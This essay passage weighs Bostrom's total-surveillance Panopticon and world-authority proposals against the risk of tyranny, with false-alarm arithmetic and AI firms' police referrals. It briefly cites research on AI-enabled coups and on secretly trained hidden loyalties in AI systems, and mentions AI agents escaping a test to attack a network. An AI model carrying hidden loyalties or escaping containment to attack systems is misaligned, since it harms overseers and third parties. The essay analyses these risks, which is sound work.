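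The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software interprets them in real time, classifying the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the video and sound to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, police may make an arrest. The software blurs intimate body parts, and the system can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

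Encryption would offer little protection from this system, because the authorities could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

In another version, the software sends each suspicious recording, with identities removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. If at least ten of them think it deserves investigation, the authorities receive the original.

Bostrom thinks the Panopticon, which is aimed at individuals and small groups, would do less for the other types of vulnerability. Police don't need to stop each polluter in advance, because dangerous emissions build up slowly and courts can punish polluters later. Stronger control at home might even make war between states more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people.

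### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the system cost around $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. When he published this in 2019, it was true at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, but not at market exchange rates. World output was roughly $135 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which put the cost at about 0.8 percent, and a little under $90 trillion at market rates, which put it at about 1.2 percent. Output at market rates has since grown to around $120 trillion. Covering 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, so the claim is now just about true by that measure as well.

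Market exchange rates seem better for cameras and chips, which cost about the same everywhere, and purchasing-power figures seem better for officers' wages. But this choice matters less than the estimate of $140 per person per year, which Bostrom doesn't derive. He says only that prices are falling and that such a system may soon be affordable. The estimate comes to 38 cents per person per day, which would have to cover the tag, the officers and the police, as well as sending and analyzing the video. Even a modest stream of one megabit per second produces about 11 gigabytes a day. Poor countries would also struggle to pay, since $140 is 14 percent of an average income of $1,000 a year.

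Bostrom adds that at this price the system would probably pay for itself, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That may be right, but only if the state used the system against ordinary crime as well as attempts at mass destruction.

### False alarms

The people whom the system is meant to stop are extremely rare, so even an accurate classifier would flag far more innocent people than plotters. On Bostrom's guess of one in a million, there are about 8,200 plotters among 8.2 billion people. If the classifier catches all of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it also flags 8.2 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter. In general, if b is the share of people who are plotting, s the share of plotters the system flags, and f the share of innocent people it flags, then

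innocent people flagged per plotter caught ≈ f ÷ (b × s)

The next table assumes that the system catches every plotter. Its last column shows how much harder the task becomes if plotters are a thousand times rarer.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number worldwide | Per plotter, if 1 in a million plots | Per plotter, if 1 in a billion plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 10,000 | 10 million |
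| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001% | 8,200 | 1 | 1,000 |

Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if this prevented another attack. If one person in a million is a plotter, reaching that ratio requires a classifier that wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of people, which would still imprison 820,000 innocent people worldwide. He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of attempting such an attack, which implies about the same ratio for people just over the threshold. To reach that threshold, the evidence against a person would have to be about 10,000 times as likely if they were plotting as if they were innocent.

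But being flagged is much milder than going to prison, and human review could remove most false alarms. In the version with 100 citizens, suppose each has a 5 percent chance of seeing something sinister in an innocent recording and a 20 percent chance of recognizing a real plot. If they judge independently, ten or more will vote to investigate 2.8 percent of the innocent recordings and 99.8 percent of the real plots. That cuts the ratio of false alarms to real plots from 1,000 to about 28. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since a gardener mixing chemicals in a shed might look like a bomb maker to almost anyone.

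The calculation so far covers a single examination of each person, but the Panopticon would monitor people continuously. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of people each day, 31 percent would be flagged at least once a year if the errors fell at random. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same chemists, gardeners and eccentrics. To wrongly flag only 0.01 percent of innocent people in a year, the system could make only one error in about 3.65 million person-days of monitoring.

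Reviewing 8.2 million recordings a day would cost little relative to a budget of $1.15 trillion. At ten minutes each, it would take about 240,000 officers working five days a week. If citizens did the reviewing, they would have to watch 820 million recordings a day, or an average of one per person every ten days.

### What AI companies already do

AI companies run a partial version of the same sequence, in which software scans, people review and police intervene. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company describes automated tools that search for signs of violence in what users write and do. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context and can close the account. They pass the more serious cases on for a fuller investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Under the policy OpenAI described in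 2025, it did not refer people who threatened only to harm themselves, in order to protect their privacy, according to Mint's *Think twice before typing!*

OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have grown quickly. As of the summer of 2025, the company typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. It announced over 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, at least 27 times as many as before. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. Police may therefore learn about most violent conversations from the company rather than through their own investigations.

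Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how accurate the referrals are. Rijo points out that the company gave no count of arrests or charges, no earlier figure for comparison, and no number of users or conversations. To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

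Another case supports the policy better. A 25-year-old man in the United States told ChatGPT how he planned to abduct, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which told investigators in Florida, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation, banned him from owning firearms and ordered him to stay away from her, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report that cites the German newspaper *Bild*.

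The best-known failure occurred before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The previous June, OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's conversations about gun violence. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it because the conversations didn't meet the criteria for an imminent threat. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the company closed the account, but the suspect opened a second one. The suspect went on to kill eight people in February. OpenAI says it would refer the case to the authorities today.

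The software worked in this case, and the error was in the rule people applied to its findings. A rule that requires an imminent threat suits emergencies, but preventive policing has to act while an attack is still months away, when a plan is hardest to tell from a fantasy. Even a referral might have changed little, since Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* reports that local police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms from it.

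A looser rule would lead to reports on more people who never hurt anyone. A Texas teenager spent hours role-playing with ChatGPT about attacking his school, and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and Mint writes that employees know of no violence by him since. Most people would probably have wanted someone to check on him, but if the police had, nobody would know whether they had prevented an attack or frightened a harmless boy. OpenAI has said that too much reporting can also do harm, for example by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

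Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Brinsa, a company founder who writes about chatbot failures, counts two referrals within six weeks and says that Anthropic has published no threshold for either. Brinsa says the other user allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Reporting such a threat seems reasonable, but a company that judges threats against itself is a poor model for impartial review.

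A rare accuracy figure comes from scanning for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests, OpenAI's new tool flagged 48 percent fewer images than the earlier tool while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). A flagged image is therefore about twice as likely to be abusive. If 10 in every 100 flagged images had been abusive before, false alarms would fall from 90 to 42. That would save reviewers a lot of work, though the article doesn't give the share of flagged images that were abusive or the number of abusive images that both tools missed. Finding these images is also easier than finding plotters, because the abuse is visible in the image, while identifying a plotter requires guessing what someone will do later.

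OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and a new one every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The company hasn't said which measurements it will include. To judge the scanning, outsiders would need to know at least how many people were flagged, how many were referred, and what investigators found in each case.

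These systems also monitor only what people type into a company's product, so anyone can avoid them by running an open-weight model on a private computer. The Panopticon would close that gap because the tag would monitor the screen, but it would have to monitor everyone to do so.

### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that a state may not have time to build anything like the Panopticon if it waits for a clear danger, as most people who dislike the prospect would presumably prefer. A laboratory might publish a result, and a few days later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The state would then have days or even hours to act, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, on top of the years needed to win political support for it.

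The argument is stronger when access spreads suddenly. In the earlier illustration, the average wait for a devastating release was about six weeks with 82 million people able to act, but about 330 years with 30,000 specialists. The longer wait leaves time to build a surveillance system if people can see access widening. AI developers usually get some notice of a dangerous ability, so Bostrom's argument applies best to discoveries that nobody was looking for.

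Total surveillance also has difficulty with new weapons, because nobody can train a classifier to recognize preparations for a weapon that nobody has invented. After the discovery, the state would have to describe the weapon to the system, and reviewers would learn the method from the recordings they watched. In the easy nukes scenario, asking 240,000 officers to look for a certain arrangement of glass, metal and a battery would come close to publishing the recipe, and asking hundreds of millions of citizens to vote on such recordings would publish it.

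Bostrom suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused until an emergency. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance and privacy, who imagines cameras in every home that the state switches on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the architecture, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle", and would be available to whoever came to power next. A system on standby would also go largely untested. Bostrom notes that some flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation. A high false-alarm rate is probably one of them.

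We can compare the two dangers with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that a sudden discovery will create a vulnerability that would devastate civilization, and that a surveillance system would prevent the devastation 80 percent of the time. The system then lowers the yearly risk of devastation by 0.08 percentage points. If lasting global tyranny would be about as bad, the system is worth building only if it raises the yearly chance of such tyranny by less than that. Nobody knows either probability to within a factor of ten, so the comparison can't settle the question. But the risk of tyranny begins when the system is ready, even if no such discovery ever comes.

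Bostrom argues that building a surveillance system carefully might still reduce the risk of tyranny. States are already gaining the power to watch their citizens, partly because people accept monitoring that is convenient or that promises to prevent crimes such as child abuse. A well-designed system built in calm times might take the place of a worse one built in panic after an attack. He concedes in a note that even a system with good safeguards might inspire others to build systems without them.

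### Sharing the keys

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as the safeguard. The system could operate only with permission from several independent parties, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose, with names and other details removed where possible.

Suppose five institutions each hold part of a digital key, and any three can unlock the recordings. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to abuse the system, the chance that at least three do is 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single keyholder. The arrangement would also rarely fail in an emergency. If each institution had an independent 10 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to respond, at least three would be available 99.1 percent of the time. But if one president appointed the heads of all five, they might all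 come under an abuser's control at once, and the chance of abuse would be close to 10 percent again.

Some technology for revealing only the information needed already exists. Police investigating a series of crimes may want to know which phones were near every scene, but collecting the full list of phones from each place exposes thousands of bystanders. The computer scientists Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford developed a way to compare such lists while they are encrypted, so that investigators learn only the numbers that appear on all of them. Airport scanners similarly let staff open only the bags that look dangerous.

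The Panopticon is harder to protect with structured transparency, because its software has to interpret nearly everything people do instead of checking for one narrow thing. Structured transparency also can't stop a government from changing the law. If a legislature made peaceful protest a prohibited act and all five keyholders obeyed, the system could be used against protesters without any safeguard failing.

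### Objections to a system that works

Even if honest officials ran an accurate system everywhere, with the public's consent, it could still discourage unconventional ideas. The American legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need privacy to develop new and unpopular ideas, and that being watched pushes them toward conventional ones. Bostrom similarly worries that if everything people said were on the record, they might stick to safe opinions for fear of public outrage.

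A defender can answer that people adapt. The British are largely used to street cameras, and plenty of people are still eccentric in public. An odd opinion would attract no attention if officers cared only about weapons of mass destruction. But street cameras don't record conversations at home, and the wearer of a tag couldn't easily verify what the officers cared about. Surveillance could also reduce safety by silencing people who want to report wrongdoing. Bostrom recommends better systems for whistleblowers, but a laboratory worker who wants to expose a dangerous experiment may not trust an institution that can hear every conversation.

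Total surveillance could strengthen or weaken trust. Bostrom suggests that with less crime, strangers could deal with one another more freely. But trusting a friend is valuable partly because the friend could let you down, and constant monitoring might make trust seem unnecessary or leave everyone suspicious.

If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and nothing else would work, these losses are small compared with the deaths of more than a billion people. But everyone would be certain to suffer them, while the benefit depends on a probability that Bostrom doesn't estimate.

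Relying on surveillance would also be dangerous if it led governments to neglect other defenses. Suppose that DNA screening and similar defenses stop 80 percent of attacks and surveillance stops 99 percent of the rest, so that only 0.2 percent succeed. If governments then let the older defenses lapse, 1 percent would succeed, which is five times as many but still far fewer than the 20 percent without surveillance. The danger would be greater if surveillance worked less well than people believed. If it stopped only 70 percent of attacks and the older defenses had lapsed, 30 percent would succeed, compared with 20 percent before the Panopticon was built.

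Surveillance wouldn't inevitably make governments complacent, since people who wear seat belts don't obviously drive more recklessly. But governments have limited money and attention, and one that spends heavily on surveillance could easily decide that it has already dealt with the problem.

### When the system fails

A flawed surveillance system might protect people for a while because attackers would overestimate it. Someone who doesn't fear prison may still give up if an attempt seems certain to fail, so surveillance could deter even some members of the apocalyptic residual. This protection would last only until a few people broke the rules, got away with it and told others.

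Using AI for more of the surveillance would reduce the number of officials who could abuse the system, but image classifiers are easy to fool. A trick that fooled one copy of the software would also fool every other copy, so an attacker could use it anywhere in the world.

Officials would also be tempted to widen the range of acts the system looks for. Once the sensors are in place, watching for another crime costs very little, and preventing crime is popular. Countries disagree about what counts as a crime, and a government that already jails protesters would have a much better tool for finding them. OpenAI's referrals show how quickly the scope can grow, even for reasons most people would accept. The company's reporting rose sharply after one terrible mistake, and in October 2026 it also announced that ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons even when they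 show no sign of violent intent.

People inside the system are a more direct danger. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a staff of 240,000 randomly chosen officers has about a one in five chance of including at least one. Would-be attackers would also have a special reason to apply, because an officer could ignore an accomplice or learn how to avoid suspicion. The safeguards Bostrom describes, in which software and other people watch the officers, would help against a lone insider but much less against the people who run the safeguards.

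Narrower surveillance avoids many of these problems. Bostrom mentions giving tags only to people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", or just keeping suspects away from the necessary equipment and materials. He thinks it may be prudent to start with partial measures such as tracking key materials and monitoring scientists inside laboratories. If a system watched 30,000 specialists and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent, it would flag 30 innocent people. With only 0.03 plotters expected in the group, the ratio of innocent people flagged to plotters would still be 1,000 to one, but investigators could treat 30 people carefully and fairly, and the monitoring could stop when the specialists went home. This would work only while the skill remained rare, because once ordinary people could make the weapon, the next attacker might never have worked in a laboratory.

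## Global governance and the danger of a world authority

Monitoring one country's laboratories does nothing about laboratories elsewhere, and a full Panopticon in that country would have the same limit. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the controls needed to prevent it. He compares a state that refuses such controls to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven, even if it is otherwise well run and refuses because its constitution protects privacy.

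The earlier illustration had 82 million people able to act and 8.2 successful attacks a year. Suppose every country except one, with 1 percent of the world's people, stopped all attacks from within its borders. The remaining country would still produce 0.082 successful attacks a year, giving a 56 percent chance of at least one within ten years, even if no plotters moved there from elsewhere.

A purely voluntary agreement would probably have such a gap. The United Nations has 193 members. If each had an independent 99 percent chance of joining and complying, the chance that all of them did would be 14 percent. Governments influence one another, so the true odds could be better, but a country might also gain from staying out, for example by attracting researchers who dislike the rules.

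Policing also can't solve problems that states cause. A government with perfect control over its citizens could still be tempted by a safe first strike, and a state that could enforce any limit on emissions at home would still need other states to adopt the same limit.

Bostrom mentions that better relations between rival states would be a gentler way to reduce Type-2a dangers. The first-strike scenario, for example, would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few governments is easier than reforming nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual, but nobody knows how to do it by a set date.

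### What the authority would have to do

Bostrom wants a reliable way to solve the gravest problems between states, even when a state has strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign one. In the first-strike scenario, a world authority could order every nuclear weapon dismantled and send inspectors with whatever access they needed, or it could keep some weapons of its own in case a state secretly rebuilt its arsenal. More generally, it would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate races to develop other dangerous technologies, and manage the worst cases of shared damage. It would not need power over other matters on which states disagree, such as taxes or schools.

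Bostrom's argument also doesn't require the authority to be democratic, or even to use only legitimate means. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, he writes, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He adds in a note that the world would then already have a weak or latent form of global governance. He presents this as the minimum the argument requires and doesn't recommend it. But this minimum doesn't specify who would hold the power or how anyone could take it away, and those questions worry his critics most.

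How reliable the authority must be depends on the danger. In the earlier example of two AI developers, the leader launched too early only if it thought its rival was more than about 44 percent likely to launch first. Inspections that convinced both developers that this probability was 30 percent would be enough to make them wait, even though neither could be sure the other would wait. If anyone could make a dangerous pathogen, one failure anywhere might cause a catastrophe. Complete nuclear disarmament would also require a very reliable authority, because a few hidden bombs would give a state a much greater advantage if no other state had any.

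### What states have managed to agree on

Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main evidence that states won't solve such problems on their own. After the Second World War, most of the Manhattan Project's scientists favored proposals such as the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear energy under international control, but they no longer had much influence. The two superpowers lived with the danger for decades and neither denied it, but they achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom points out that giving up most of their weapons could have greatly reduced the danger and saved the world more than ten trillion dollars.

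The optimistic belief that governments would have found the will to act if the danger had been greater is, in Bostrom's words, "rather shaky ground" on which to rest the fate of civilization. A more dangerous weapon would frighten governments more, but it might also give them a stronger reason to keep it.

In a note, Bostrom says that efforts against global warming don't reassure him, but he counts the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, as a success. He doesn't explain why it worked, but fairly few companies made the chemicals, industry found substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Efforts to control nuclear weapons have none of these advantages, and the governments that own the weapons believe they provide safety. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a good model for something like DNA screening,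 where suppliers want access to foreign markets, but a poor one for a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful states by definition have an incentive to do the dangerous thing.

The existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are more hopeful about bans. They recount in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and that a 1976 convention against such methods seems to have ended most research on them. This shows that states can give up a military technology, but weather control was never as useful to them as nuclear weapons.

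Even a successful negotiation may take too long. Governments have to explain the problem, answer objections, settle the details and set up inspections, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom warns that protection may have to be in place soon after a danger becomes obvious, or even before, if people go on denying the danger or officials can't explain it without revealing how to cause it. He therefore doubts that the world can wait for a vulnerability to appear and then cooperate. But an authority built in advance, like a surveillance system, would bring its own risks immediately.

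### Why a world state could be worse than the danger

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* contains the most direct attack on this part of Bostrom's argument. Tabarrok observes that states caused the human disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold of killing 15 percent of the world's population. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of humanity, the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's people, and communist China and the Soviet Union together probably killed upward of 100 million. None of these reached the threshold, and the 100 million were about 4 percent of the people alive in 1950. The Mongol case also supports the argument for a world authority, since preventing wars of conquest is one of the main reasons to want one. But many of the worst killings took place within a single state's borders, and a world authority could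 commit killings of that kind itself.

Tabarrok thinks a world state would have reasons to kill even if its leaders sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophes. It could do its job only while it kept power, so it would have to find and suppress its opponents. He expects at least 15 percent of people to resent it strongly, and suggests that executing dissenters could itself become a catastrophe. The state would also look for scapegoats. It would hold back harmless inventions, because new industries create new rich people who want political influence, as merchants did in feudal Europe. It would also develop the most dangerous technologies for itself, starting with nuclear weapons and an AI system that watches everyone and can send armed police.

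The step from resentment to mass execution is the weakest in this argument. The economist Bryan Caplan, who is just as hostile to world government, writes in his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that a regime can keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, as happened after Stalin. A world state might therefore never approach the death toll Tabarrok fears, but a regime that can control people by jailing so few could last a very long time.

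Tabarrok also objects that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Most governments could tax pollution within their own borders, yet many subsidize fossil fuels because the few who benefit lobby harder than the many who pay. A world state could spread the cost of such favors over billions of people, giving each person less reason to object. Preventing a plague is easier to agree on than cutting a subsidy because the plague would also endanger officials, but the danger to themselves did not stop officials from keeping thousands of nuclear warheads on alert. A world authority would probably prevent fewer catastrophes than it was designed to.

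He still thinks states could reduce some risks through more moderate agreements and monitoring, like those that have restrained nuclear weapons, without creating a world state. Bostrom would probably welcome these measures too, as partial protection.

### How long a world tyranny could last

In a 2005 Econlib blog post, Caplan writes that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they "did not last very long". The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

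His chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's book explains why. The regimes had the means to continue, but new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, so they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting off contact with foreigners, but then it could no longer borrow their ideas, and it would fall behind until its neighbors could remove it at little risk.

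A world state would have no neighbors, so its officials could not compare it with anything better, and it could stagnate without falling behind. Caplan expects stagnation to make it more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. He thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be quite stable, provided that none of them liberalized and made the others look bad.

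The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that ordinary people under a world government would also be unable to "vote with their feet" by moving somewhere with better policies. Caplan adds that competition for people and capital gives governments a reason to treat citizens well, and that having many governments lets people see which policies work.

North Korea is hard for his theory to explain. It has survived for more than 75 years and passed power from father to son twice, though it borders one of the world's richest countries. Perhaps isolation works better than he allows, at least for a state with nuclear weapons and a powerful friend. If so, the freer world is a less reliable protection than he believes, and losing it would matter somewhat less.

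Writing at Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year. He admits the figure is a guess and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the risk. The figure allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms, so his estimate for a world that already has one must be higher.

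80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that a stable totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competitors, internal resistance, and political and social change. The difficulty of doing all this is a good reason to think that stable world tyranny is unlikely today. It is less reassuring about Bostrom's proposal, because much of the first task would already be done for anyone who captured a world authority.

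### Emergencies and loyal machines

Cremer and Kemp are concerned with how governments gain power. They call the harm a remedy might do "response risk" and think researchers of existential risk have neglected it. Governments have often used a threat to justify emergency powers and then kept those powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its broad provisions were the basis for much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Nuclear weapons led the country to give its president sole power to start a nuclear war, and President Nixon boasted that he could have seventy million people dead in twenty-five minutes with one telephone call.

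Cremer and Kemp call this tendency the "Stomp Reflex". They fear that aspiring autocrats could use Bostrom's recommendations to undermine democratic institutions. They also cite a study that found natural disasters killed more people where governments had more emergency powers available, after accounting for the size of the disaster. That finding may partly reflect other differences between countries, so it is weak evidence that the powers cause deaths. The nuclear example is stronger, because the threat was real and the response still concentrated power without clearly making anyone safer.

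Their remedy is more democracy, with citizens' assemblies debating which risks to take and ordinary people approving the policies that experts recommend. They argue that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars, and that varied groups make better judgments than small groups of experts. This would be a useful check in calm times, but it might fail in the situation Bostrom describes, in which several cities have been destroyed and most voters want harsh measures. There is also no worldwide electorate, so each country's citizens would be deciding about risks that fall partly on everyone else.

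*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could make it easier to seize power. Someone who wants to overthrow a government has always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems did that work, a few people could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to them. Davidson and his coauthors also worry that someone might secretly train such loyalty into a widely used system, or that a few leaders might have sole access to AI that is very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend building systems that won't assist a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones.

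Their argument also bears on Caplan's theory that totalitarian regimes softened because people inside them stopped believing. Caplan therefore doubted that surveillance alone would make tyranny last longer, and worried more about brain scans that could expose secret skeptics or medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. A government staffed largely by obedient AI systems would have few people inside it who could lose faith. This would be dangerous in any country, and more so in an authority with no outside rival. The risk also makes Bostrom's dominant superpower look worse, since a small group that took control of that country would also control the world's emergency powers.

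### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

We can write the choice as an inequality. Let C be the chance of civilizational devastation over some period if nobody creates a new authority, and r the share of that chance that the authority would remove. Let T be the chance of lasting tyranny that the authority would add, and k how bad such a tyranny would be compared with devastation. If we leave out all other costs and benefits, the authority is worth having when

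r × C > k × T

Suppose that C is 10 percent and that the authority cuts it to 5 percent but adds a 3 percent chance of tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as devastation, the authority is worth having, because it removes more risk than it adds. If tyranny is twice as bad, the authority is not worth having, because a 3 percent chance of tyranny is then as bad as a 6 percent chance of devastation. The benefit and the harm are equal when tyranny is about 1.7 times as bad as devastation.

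The value of k depends on what we mean by devastation. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 percent of humanity, after which the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years could easily be worse than that, so k could be well above 1. If devastation meant extinction, most people would probably put k below 1, since people living under a tyranny might one day be free of it. A low threshold for devastation makes both C and k larger, so it helps the case for an authority less than it first appears to.

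Comparing a world authority with doing nothing also makes the authority look too good, because smaller measures are available. The next table uses invented figures and keeps C at 10 percent. Its first option is an inspection agreement that covers only one or two technologies.

| | Devastation risk removed | Tyranny risk added | Net gain if equally bad | Net gain if tyranny is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
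| Narrow inspection agreement | 2 points | 0.2 points | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| World authority | 5 points | 3 points | 2.0 | −1.0 |

If devastation and tyranny are equally bad, the world authority is slightly better than the narrow agreement, because it lowers the risk of devastation by 3 more points and raises the risk of tyranny by 2.8 more. If tyranny is even 10 percent worse than devastation, the narrow agreement is better, although the world authority is still better than nothing.

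Bostrom's reply concerns T. He argues that a careful surveillance project could replace a worse, hurried one, and the same may be true of a world authority. In a note to his chapter, Caplan reports that Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. If so, T would be negative, and the authority would be worthwhile however bad tyranny is.

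The reply works only if the careful project is much safer than the hurried one. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a crisis will lead governments to create a world authority in a panic, and a 25 percent chance that such an authority would become a tyranny. Without a careful project, the risk of tyranny is then 5 percent. A careful project would certainly create an authority, so it lowers the risk only if that authority has less than a 5 percent chance of becoming a tyranny, compared with 25 percent for the hurried one.

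Caplan isn't persuaded and expects any world government to begin democratically or not at all, because a country that made a decisive breakthrough could not keep it to itself long enough to subdue the others. He thinks the danger comes later, when a democratic world government decays and no free country is left as a "safety valve". Bostrom had suggested that AI could be a decisive breakthrough. Rivals have so far copied AI abilities within months, which supports Caplan, but a lead of a few months could matter more if AI greatly accelerated its own development.

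Caplan accepts the logic of the inequality. He writes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks people have usually overestimated how intolerable their problems were, so he would use a low value for C.

### What governments have agreed about AI

No existing arrangement for AI has the kind of authority Bostrom describes. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It may make companies more careful, but it can't stop one that decides to race ahead,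 and it doesn't cover foreign developers.

Four days earlier, the United States had announced an agreement with China to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments use different names for the talks, and neither has accepted a limit on what it may build. The channel could still reduce a Type-2a danger. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident. The message would help only if Beijing believed it, and regular talks might make that more likely.

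The European Union has more legal power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Companies that want European customers therefore have a reason to comply, much as the Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join. But a model withdrawn from Europe can remain on sale elsewhere, and a developer can avoid the rules by staying out of the European market. The Commission also can't easily recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

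Supporters of an international halt want much more. *The Problem* (2024) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, and that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert this. In terms of the inequality, these researchers put C very high. If C were 90 percent and a halt cut it in half, the halt would be worthwhile even if it added a 20 percent chance of a tyranny twice as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who put C at 2 percent would reject the same halt if it added more than half a percentage point to the chance of that tyranny. Much of the disagreement about a halt is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and better evidence on that would do more to settle it than arguments about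 tyranny.

A halt might not need a world government. The United States and China could agree to it and press other countries to join, since the largest models need huge numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. But someone would have to deal with a country that refused. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Cremer and Kemp find a similar idea in Bostrom's earlier work, where he argued that if a country went ahead with a technology that could destroy the biosphere, outside any international control, others should treat this as an act of aggression and might be justified in striking first. Such a strike against a nuclear power could start the war that global governance is supposed to prevent.

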